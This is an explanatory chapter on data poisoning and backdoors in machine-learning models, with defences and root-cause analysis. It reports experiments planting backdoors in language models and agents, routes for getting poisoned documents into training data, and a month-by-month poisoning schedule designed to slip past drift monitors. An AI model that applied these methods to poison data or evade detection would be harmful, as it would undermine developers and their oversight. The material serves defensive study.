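Researchers have tested several of these routes in experiments. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. Wan and colleagues (2023) found that 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to give arbitrary words a negative meaning for a language model, and Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor through human feedback, the judgements that developers use to train a model towards answers people prefer. An attacker might also infiltrate the outside contractors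 who often supply fine-tuning data, but the paper notes that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web data.

A model that keeps learning from live traffic gives an attacker repeated chances to poison it. If a streaming service retrains its discount model every month, an attacker who runs scripted accounts can see which accounts get discounts and adjust the scripted ones before the next training run. But later clean data may weaken the poison's effect, so the attacker may have to keep adding poisoned data.

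Attacks on a chatbot's document store need no training. If an outsider edits a help page that the chatbot retrieves, its answers can change the same day, and they change back once somebody corrects the page. A page planted for training has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, which may be months later, but deleting the page afterwards doesn't remove what that model has learned. One planted web page could cause harm through both retrieval and training.

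### About 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in 2024. Larger models usually train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents, which should make larger models harder to attack.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. In separate runs, they trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.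 They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably degraded above that level. At the end of training, the rise was more than 200 for models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

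At the standard amount of text, the 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, make up a shrinking share of the data:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

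For the largest model, an attacker who followed the older assumption would have prepared about 600 times as many documents as this backdoor needed.

A second set of experiments tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many came in the same batch, which fits the idea that the number of separate learning steps matters.

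The fine-tuning runs tested a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed, and the model still refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. With the language-switching backdoor, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

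The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can vary with training conditions. In one series of GPT-3.5 runs, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

### Getting documents into the training data

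An attacker still has to get the documents into somebody's dataset. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could do this. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could do it and what it would cost.

Some image datasets list web addresses and captions, and users have to download the images from the original sites. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. Some of the sites' domain names have since expired, and a new owner can put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year. Researchers bought a few expired domains, left them empty, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

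To test whether poisoning a tiny share of a dataset could affect a model, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. They couldn't change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture, without a trigger, 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter reject a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

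Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. The snapshots are taken at predictable times, so an attacker can make an edit just before one that is saved before volunteers undo it.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and gave the most popular download tool a patch to support integrity checks, which use a code computed from each file to reveal whether it has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted these checks, but three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no such codes.

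Language models also take most of their text from general web crawls, where an attacker can't easily predict which pages will end up in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would get that far. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In 71.9% of those cases, a planted comment survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for language and quality. Altogether,

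0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of pages. That sounds small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training dataset whose filters the study used. To place 250 documents at this rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages.

The estimate comes from a simulation. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into stored copies of pages, because live posts could have harmed real sites. Many sites may block automated comments in ways that a stored copy doesn't show, and the study tested only one developer's filters. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which removes some kinds of poisoned text more than others. In a test of this step, about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning, but gibberish like that in the best-known experiment, by Souly and colleagues, disappeared. The documents in that experiment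 might therefore never have reached a model trained on rewritten text.

### What survives later training

A chatbot goes through several more stages of training after pretraining on web text. Souly and colleagues didn't establish whether a backdoor survives a realistic version of those stages, but they tested a simple substitute on the language-switching backdoor by training poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia it fell almost to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not have any such examples.

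The study also does not show whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviour. Gibberish and a change of language are easy to measure during the original training, but compliance with harmful requests is harder to measure at that stage because a model without safety training will comply anyway. The fine-tuning runs did cover harmful requests, but in those runs the attacker had access to a dataset much smaller and more closely controlled than the web.

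Two studies from 2026 tested whether the effects of poisoned web text persist through later training, and their results differ. Graf and colleagues planted texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of this effect, leaving the poisoned model at 54.0% and the clean one at 51.3%, though smaller models kept more of it.

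In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship with size. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an *agent*, a system that acts by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a program the attacker chose. The table shows the share of prompts on which this happened at least once in 32 attempts.

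| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in a user's request | Rare trigger that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures look high because an attack counts as successful if any of 32 attempts works. If every prompt were equally vulnerable and each attempt independent, an agent that ran the attacker's command in only 8% of attempts would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that an attacker may get many chances and needs only one success. On ordinary test prompts, the poisoned agents never ran the attacker's command, and their scores on tests of general ability were within a point of those of clean models.

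The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. General conversational training could shift a preference for Boeing because the preference affects ordinary questions, whereas the same training may not remove a backdoor, whose trigger rarely appears in clean data. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and all the models studied are small by current standards.

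Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison in the largest model, with the rare trigger. When they cut the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single run. The smaller amount is still ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish in models up to three times as large, so a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to need far more poison. The experiment can't show whether such an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

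### Demonstrations and incidents

All of these results are demonstrations in which researchers poisoned models or copies of data they controlled. In an incident, an outsider would change real training data to influence somebody else's model. The streaming fraud described earlier came close, but the people behind it aimed to earn royalties.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison image datasets by searching for websites whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. In CC3M, a set of about 3 million captioned images, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one match. A domain reseller had bought it and was returning an advertisement in place of each image. New copies of the dataset would have included these advertisements, but apparently by accident.

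They found no malicious changes in LAION-400M either. These results are only weak evidence that attacks are rare. The search covered one method of attack on two datasets and ended in 2022. For LAION-400M, the researchers could inspect only a sample of a few thousand domains. About 175 million of its images had also changed within months of the dataset's release, usually for innocent reasons, so the 1,000 replacements in the team's own experiment would have made up only about one in 175,000 changes.

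## Detecting poisoned data and poisoned models

Most changes to web data are not malicious, so defences check for signs of poisoning more specific than a change in the data, or limit the harm that any single record can do. Li and colleagues group defences by whether they act before, during or after training, and the table follows that order.

| Defence | What it needs | What it produces | Main cost | How an attacker can get past it |
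|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | A record of where each item came from | Items from unknown or altered sources | Keeping the records | Use a source that passes the check |
| Deduplication | The items themselves | One copy of each item | Comparing every item with the rest | Make every item different |
| Outlier filter | The features of each record | Unusual records to remove | Loss of rare but genuine cases | Copy ordinary values |
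| Spectral signatures | A network trained on the suspect data | Records with high scores to remove | A second training run | Make poisoned records resemble clean ones inside the network |
| Robust averaging | A separate update from each record or participant | A model that extreme updates affect less | More computation at every step | Make many small changes |
| Partitioning | Data divided into parts | A vote with a guarantee | Many models and lower accuracy | Add more records than the guarantee covers |
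| Activation clustering | The model and its training data | A small, separate group of records | One pass through the data | Make poisoned records resemble clean ones inside the network |
| Trigger search | The model and some clean inputs | A suspected trigger | One search for each possible output | Use a large, subtle or complicated trigger |
| Internal probe | Examples of good and bad behaviour | A warning score for each request | Collecting the examples | Plant behaviour unlike the examples |

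### Checks on the data before training

A provenance check groups records by the account, website or contractor that supplied them. The 540 scripted accounts in the churn example behave like real subscribers, but many may share a payment card or a device, and one such link can expose a whole batch. The integrity codes that Carlini and colleagues recommended are also a provenance check, but a file's code will still match if the file was already poisoned when somebody computed it.

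Deduplication removes copies, so it works against an attacker who posts the same text on thousands of pages. It would not have removed the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, because each began with up to 1,000 characters from a different real document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. A language-quality filter would have been more likely to remove them, because the random tokens are gibberish.

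An outlier filter measures how far each record is from its nearest neighbours and removes the most distant ones. It does not remove the scripted accounts, because they look like light listeners who renew, and 180 of the 260 genuine light listeners renew. The filter may instead remove a real subscriber who plays music for 20 hours a day.

### Spectral signatures

Poison that looks ordinary in the raw data may stand out inside a trained neural network. Before a network gives its answer, it turns each input into a list of numbers called a *representation*. A trigger is an excellent clue to the label the attacker wants, so training tends to make it prominent there. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to filter training data:

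1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every record i with a given label, take the representation rᵢ from one of the network's later layers. Calculate the average, r̄, for that label.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred representations, rᵢ − r̄, vary the most. A standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition does this.
4. Give each record the score [(rᵢ − r̄) · v]², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
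5. Remove the records with the highest scores, then train a new network on the rest. The number to remove for each label is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned records that the defender expects.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with a variance of 1 among clean records. Poisoned records make up 5% of the data and are 12 units higher on the first number. They raise its variance to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 7.8, while the variance of the second number stays at 1, so v points along the first number. They also raise the first number's average by 0.6. A typical clean record scores between 0.2 and 2.6, and a typical poisoned one scores about 130.

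If only 0.1% of the records were poisoned, they would raise the variance to 1.14. Any harmless difference with a larger variance, such as the one between day and night photographs, would then determine v, and the filter would remove the wrong records. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if their averages are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the poisoned share. The required gap is 11 standard deviations when 5% of the records are poisoned and 77 when 0.1% are. Smaller gaps may also work, but the proof doesn't cover them.

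The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger. In most runs, the filter removed all or nearly all of them. In one of the worst cases it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned data.

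The filter also removes a lot of clean data. A defender who expects up to 500 poisoned images has to remove 750 from every class, because any class could be the target. This discards about 7,000 clean images to catch 500 poisoned ones. In these tests, discarding this data hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 92% and 93%.

An attacker can defeat the spectral filter by making the network represent poisoned and clean records similarly. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that have correct labels and don't show the trigger. The researchers gave the filter the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and let it flag 135 images, but it found none of the poisoned ones in most tests, and almost half in only one. Newer defences still use the same score. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it when many participants train a shared model, and calculates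 the scores separately on each participant's data.

### Limiting the influence of each record

A defender can also leave the poison in the data and reduce its effect during training. Ordinary training averages the changes that different records, or different participants, would make to the model. If nine participants propose a change of 1 and a tenth proposes 100, the average is 10.9 but the median is 1. *Robust averaging* uses the median or a similar statistic, so a few extreme proposals have little effect. An attacker can get around this by spreading the change over many records so that none looks extreme. Robust averaging works best against attacks that make a model worse in general. Tran and colleagues tried related techniques on their backdoors and found that the techniques did not reliably identify the poisoned images.

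Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a defence that comes with a proof. With 1,000 parts, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a *hash* of each record, which is a number that depends only on the record's own contents. Divide it by 1,000 and use the remainder to assign the record to a part.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let all 1,000 models vote on each new case, and return the answer with the most votes.

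Suppose 700 models predict that a subscriber will renew and 300 predict that she will leave. An attacker who inserts a record changes the contents of one part, and so at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the leading answer and gives one to the other, which reduces the lead of 400 by two. After 199 insertions, the vote is at worst 501 to 499. After 200 it could be 500 to 500, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general, the number of insertions that cannot change the answer is

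(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. This gives 199 or 200. Changing an existing record counts twice, because it removes the record from one part and may insert it in another, so the answer is safe against only about 100 altered records.

The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the insertions, but it ensures only that they won't change the answer, not that the answer was right. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would be safe against at most 500 insertions, fewer than the 540 scripted accounts. The service would also need far more data, because the 1,000 subscribers in the reference month would provide only about one record per model.

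Small parts make weak models. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with total training times worked out for a single graphics processor.

| Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions that half of test images withstand | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 300 minutes |

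With 1,000 parts, each model learns from about 50 photographs, and the vote is wrong more than half the time. Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a vote of 1,200 models was 95.9% accurate, and half of its answers could withstand 448 changes.

Less accuracy is also lost if the attacker can change only labels, like the contractor in the churn example. Each model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

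A defense against data poisoning can take less time to train than a single large network but more time to make predictions. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained smaller networks on smaller parts of a set of 1.28 million images. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. But classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, and a live service would need that extra time for every prediction.

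Later methods get more protection from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping parts of the training data, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting. There may be little room for improvement beyond this. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if it uses the most data-efficient learning method, but this depends on a conjecture that nobody has proved in general.

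Partitioning suits models that choose from a short list of answers, but it looks impractical for a large language model. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens, and splitting those into 1,000 parts would leave each model with 260 million.

### Inspecting the finished model

*Activation clustering* uses the same kind of representations as spectral signatures, but splits each label's representations into two groups. If one group is small and clearly separate, an engineer checks its records. But clean data can also form groups, so a class called "pets" might divide into cats and dogs. Tran and colleagues created this class to test whether the extra variety would hide poison from their spectral filter. The filter still removed every poisoned image, so in that case the trigger stood out more than the difference between cats and dogs.

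A *trigger search* looks for backdoors in a model without using the training data. The software runs a separate search for each possible output, looking for the smallest change that makes the model give that output on a whole set of clean inputs. If changing three pixels makes the model label any photograph "bird", while every other class takes hundreds, the "bird" output probably has a backdoor.

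Text is harder to search for triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three tokens, and a string close to the right one may not activate it. When Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with strings that resembled the trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally. Li and colleagues also list attacks in which the trigger is a style of writing rather than a string. A search for triggers can't find the effect of the 540 scripted accounts either, because they change predictions for all light listeners without any trigger.

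An *internal probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input. The team runs the model on examples of normal and harmful behaviour, records the numbers and trains the probe to tell the two apart. The probe then scores live requests with little extra computation. It can catch a backdoor in use even if the team doesn't know the trigger, as long as the planted behaviour produces internal patterns like those in the examples. It can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

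### Why routine monitoring misses backdoors

The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues came to 420,000 tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000042%, or one token in 24 million. If documents in the corpus average 1,000 tokens, about one document in 40 million would be poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have one chance in 4,000 of seeing a poisoned one. (The experiments used much smaller corpora.)

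A drift monitor does no better. If a share ε of the data is poisoned and the rest is unchanged, the new distribution is

F_now = (1 − ε) · F_ref + ε · F_poison

so the largest gap between F_now and F_ref, which is the KS statistic, can't exceed ε. Here that is 0.000000025. With a million records on each side, the KS test needs a gap of 0.0019, about 76,000 times as large.

Testing accuracy on held-out data also fails to reveal a backdoor when the test cases don't contain its trigger. If a share t of the cases contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower measured accuracy by at most t, and an attacker who picks a rare trigger keeps t at zero. Fendley and colleagues list normal performance on clean inputs among the standard measures of a successful attack, since a visible loss of accuracy would raise suspicion. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned through fine-tuning did about as well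 as clean ones on standard tests of ability. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) warns that developers of code models might prefer the poisoned version. The attacks it studied always succeeded, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

Held-out data can also be poisoned. Suppose the streaming service sets aside a random fifth of its records for testing after the 540 accounts have joined. About 10% of the apparent light listeners in the test set leave, as the model predicts, so the model looks well calibrated even though 31% of genuine light listeners leave. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) examines whether validation accuracy can reveal an attack while a model is learning a poisoned task. Validation accuracy agreed with accuracy on separate test data when the task was clean, but the test accuracy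 dropped significantly after an attack. A test set is useful for detecting poisoning only if it comes from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

### Poisoning disguised as natural drift

If all 540 accounts joined in one month, the recorded share of light listeners would double from 26% to 52%, and almost any drift monitor would detect the change. An attacker can avoid this by adding the accounts gradually.

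Suppose the service retrains every month. It rejects a new model if the predicted risk for light listeners differs from last month's by more than 3 percentage points, and it compares successive months' data with a KS test. We assume in the table that genuine subscribers don't change.

| Month | Scripted accounts | Apparent share of light listeners who leave | Light listeners as a share of subscribers |
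|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.8% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 26 | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 60 | 25.0% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 104 | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| 4 | 161 | 19.0% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 240 | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| 6 | 355 | 13.0% | 45.4% |
| 7 | 436 | 11.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 | 540 | 10.0% | 51.9% |

The apparent risk never moves by more than 3 points in a month. The share of light listeners moves by at most 5.1 points, just under the KS threshold of 5.3 for samples of that size. The service therefore accepts all eight models, and each becomes the baseline for the next.

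A comparison with month 0 would raise an alarm but wouldn't show that there was an attack. Audiences change over eight months, and an engineer might well decide that the old baseline was out of date. A more useful check is to test every new model on subscribers whose identity the service has verified. By month 8 the model would predict that 10% of the light listeners in that group will leave, when 31% do. The service has to keep the group current, or real changes in behaviour will also look like errors.

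Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two ways to poison a data stream. An attacker can insert isolated bad records, which usually don't cause a false alarm but can slow a model's adaptation to real drift. An attacker can also insert a coherent group of records that looks like a new pattern of behaviour. Outlier filters miss such a group because its records resemble each other. The group can make a model adapt to a change that never happened, or cancel its adaptation to a real one. It can also waste money, because a team that pays experts to label unusual cases will pay them to label the attacker's records.

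Korycki and Krawczyk propose a robust detector that learns a compressed description of recent data and tracks its error in reconstructing each new batch. They assume that real drift becomes more common over time, while attacks are intermittent and affect a small share of records. The attacker in the table breaks this assumption, because the number of scripted accounts grows steadily until they make up a third of all subscribers.

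Guarantees for repeated training have similar limits. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) combines votes from models trained on different periods, and can prove that a prediction is safe if the poisoning began recently enough or lasted briefly enough. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that checks tasks against each other as they arrive, and proves that learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. Poisoning every tenth task indefinitely would break that condition.

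Some systems also keep a store of old examples and reuse them at every update so the model doesn't forget what it has learned. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that this makes the store a natural target for attackers. One wrong label in it affects every later update, and the damage accumulates without further work by the attacker.

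### Drift detectors under attack

An attacker can also target the drift detector. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed model, but an attacker chooses changes based on how that model behaves. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detection schemes miss drift that follows certain patterns. For example, a test that compares one whole week with the next can't detect a change that happens every Monday and reverses every Thursday, because each week contains the same mix of data.

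In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a malware classifier and a drift detector together. In most of their tests, analysts inspect the 500 files that the detector ranks as most unlike the training data. A malicious file gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and it is not among those 500.

The attackers know a tenth of the training data. They design a trigger, which is a fixed set of changes that leave a program working, such as extra unused space in the file. They add it to harmless programs, which keep their correct labels. The security team retrains both models on the files its detector ranked as most unusual, so poisoned files can enter the training data through the detector's ranking. To isolate the effect of poisoning, the researchers add only poisoned files at this step.

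After attackers added 100 poisoned files to a training set of about 22,000, the classifier accepted between 87% and 100% of malware carrying their trigger, depending on the trigger's design. The same triggers also fooled an unpoisoned classifier between 96% and 100% of the time, so poisoning the classifier added little or nothing in this setting.

Getting past both defences was harder, and adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Some of the detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file and reconstructs it. To reconstruct many poisoned files accurately, the autoencoder has to keep them distinct, and there isn't enough room for this near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore moves files with the trigger further out, where they look more unusual.

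A security team could not rely on this protection without knowing how the attacker had designed the trigger. In one test with a small autoencoder, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance of triggered malware from the centre of the harmless class. When the attackers designed the trigger with a different kind of network, the distance hardly changed. With a larger autoencoder, it fell slightly.

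### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even better tests will not find every backdoor. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and receives the finished product.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a malicious trainer can add a hidden check to any model that customers can't detect if they can only send inputs and look at the answers. The check changes the answer only if part of the input contains a valid digital signature, which can't be produced without a secret key. A simpler check for one secret 128-bit number illustrates why testing fails. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a billion tests a second for a century would cover about one in 10²⁰ of them.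 Unlike a fixed secret number, signatures also prevent somebody who sees one triggered input from making another.

The other result applies even if the customer can inspect the training data and every parameter. For certain simple models that rely on random numbers, the trainer can choose those numbers so that they contain a backdoor but look random. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. Clustering, trigger searches and probes would therefore all fail on such a model.

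These proofs assume that the attacker controls the training, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. They don't show that someone who can only add records to a dataset could plant an equally well-hidden backdoor. The result about full inspection also doesn't cover the large neural networks in common use. An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. For example, a customer can get rid of it by training a new model from scratch on trusted data.

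Recent experiments have the opposite limitation. They use realistic models and attacks, but each result holds only for the combinations the researchers tried. Yang and colleagues tested two families of detector on two collections of malware, and the outcome changed with the size of the autoencoder. The 2025 study of poisoned tasks found that with stricter settings, its detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. A clean result from such a detector is evidence that the attacks it can recognise are absent. The streaming service, which trains its own churn model, could reasonably combine several detectors with checks on who supplied the data. If it downloaded a finished model from a supplier it didn't trust, no set of tests could rule out a backdoor.

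## Why the cause of a failure is hard to find

A drift alarm or a fall in accuracy shows a team that something has changed, and roughly when. To repair the damage, the team also has to find the *root cause*, which is the change or fault whose removal would end the failure. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, isolating the root cause was the most frequently reported challenge, described in 31 of the 94 sources. This is a count of documents, many of them vendors' web pages, so it doesn't measure how often teams have trouble finding the cause. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the analysis by hand.

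### The symptom appears far from the fault

In the earlier example of the streaming service, when the join to the listening log breaks, the first sign of trouble may come several steps later, when somebody notices the cost of the extra discounts. Every step after the join works correctly on the data it receives, so an engineer who inspects only one of those steps will find no error.

Participants in Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups described several failures like this. One noticed that a model was handling far fewer requests than usual and traced the drop to a feature that was arriving empty from upstream. Another team discovered "after a few months" that one of its filters had excluded a quarter of its data. The team tracked measures such as row counts on its source tables, but the filter came later in the pipeline. Rules about individual values would not have caught the problem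 either, because the rows that pass a filter are still valid.

Gaps in monitoring make it harder to trace a failure to its cause. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application that uses the output. None of their sources covered monitoring of all five. Four may be complete coverage for a system without an agent, such as a churn model, but only eight sources covered that many.

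Engineers can often fix an obvious failure quickly. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update broke login and other functions at OpenAI (2026), and all services had recovered within three hours of the first errors. But even obvious failures can look like several unrelated ones. In another incident, OpenAI traced slow responses in its programming interface, wrongly rejected requests in its coding tool Codex, and failed logins in ChatGPT to a single configuration change, which had made one internal service repeatedly open connections to a shared system until it ran short of capacity.

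The cause of a failure may also lie outside the model and its data. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, classified outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the pipeline being spread across many computers. McGlohon (2021), also describing experience at Google, lists the usual causes as badly checked releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

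Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of outages from 2010 to 2017 across the company's services, whether or not they used machine learning. It separates the root cause from the *trigger*, the event that started the outage. New program code triggered 37% of the outages and new configuration 31%, compared with 9% for changes in user behaviour and 6% for data-processing pipelines. Engineers therefore have good reason to look first at what changed just before a failure. But people write postmortems about outages they notice, so these figures probably understate slow losses of accuracy.

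### A model mixes its inputs

In ordinary software, an engineer can often test one component on its own. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this impossible because a model learns to use each input in combination with all the others. They call this *entanglement* and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose a simplified model estimates how engaged subscribers are from their weekly plays and weekly minutes. Each feature equals engagement plus a random error. If engagement has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, with variances v₁ and v₂, the best weight for feature i is

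wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

When both error variances are 0.5, each feature gets a weight of 0.40. If a bug then adds random errors to the play counts, raising v₁ to 2, and the service retrains the model, the weight on plays falls to 0.14 and the weight on minutes rises to 0.57, although the data on minutes hasn't changed. An engineer comparing the old and new models would see that both weights had changed. The churn model described earlier has 76 features, and its decision trees don't even have a single weight for each.

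Entanglement can also make a repair look like a fault. Sculley and colleagues warn that a model may have adapted to an input that was always wrong. Suppose the play counter has always missed every second play. The model has learned that fewer than 10 recorded plays a week, or 20 actual plays, means a high risk of leaving. When another team fixes the counter, a subscriber who plays 16 songs a week goes from 8 recorded plays to 16, and the model stops flagging her. Accuracy falls on the day of the repair, and bringing back the bug would restore it. The repair is the root cause of this failure under the definition above.

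A model can also depend on another model's errors. A team with a churn model might train a small second model to correct its scores for annual subscribers. Improving the first model can then make the second one worse, because the second learned to correct errors that no longer occur. Sculley and colleagues describe chains of such corrections in which improving any single model harms the whole system.

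### Scores vary by chance

An engineer who changes something and measures accuracy again will usually get a different number, even if the change had no effect. Suppose a team tests a chatbot on 500 questions, and the chatbot has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. Scores from two runs of the same chatbot will differ by at least 3 percentage points about a quarter of the time. If the team makes 20 such comparisons after a suspicious change, the chance that at least one score will fall by at least 3 points is more than 90%, even if nothing is wrong.

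Many testing tools don't help find the cause of a failure. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses, the programs that run a model on a set of test questions and calculate its score. Only 22.8% estimated the uncertainty of their scores, and only 8.8% could raise an alert when a score fell between runs. A bug in the harness may also shift the score slightly instead of producing an error message, so the model can look slightly worse when the fault is in the test.

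### Several faults at once

When a pipeline has two faults, a correct repair can look like a failure. If one fault lowers accuracy by 2 points and the other by 3, fixing the first recovers only 2 of the 5 points, and the engineer may conclude that this fault had not caused the drop and undo the repair.

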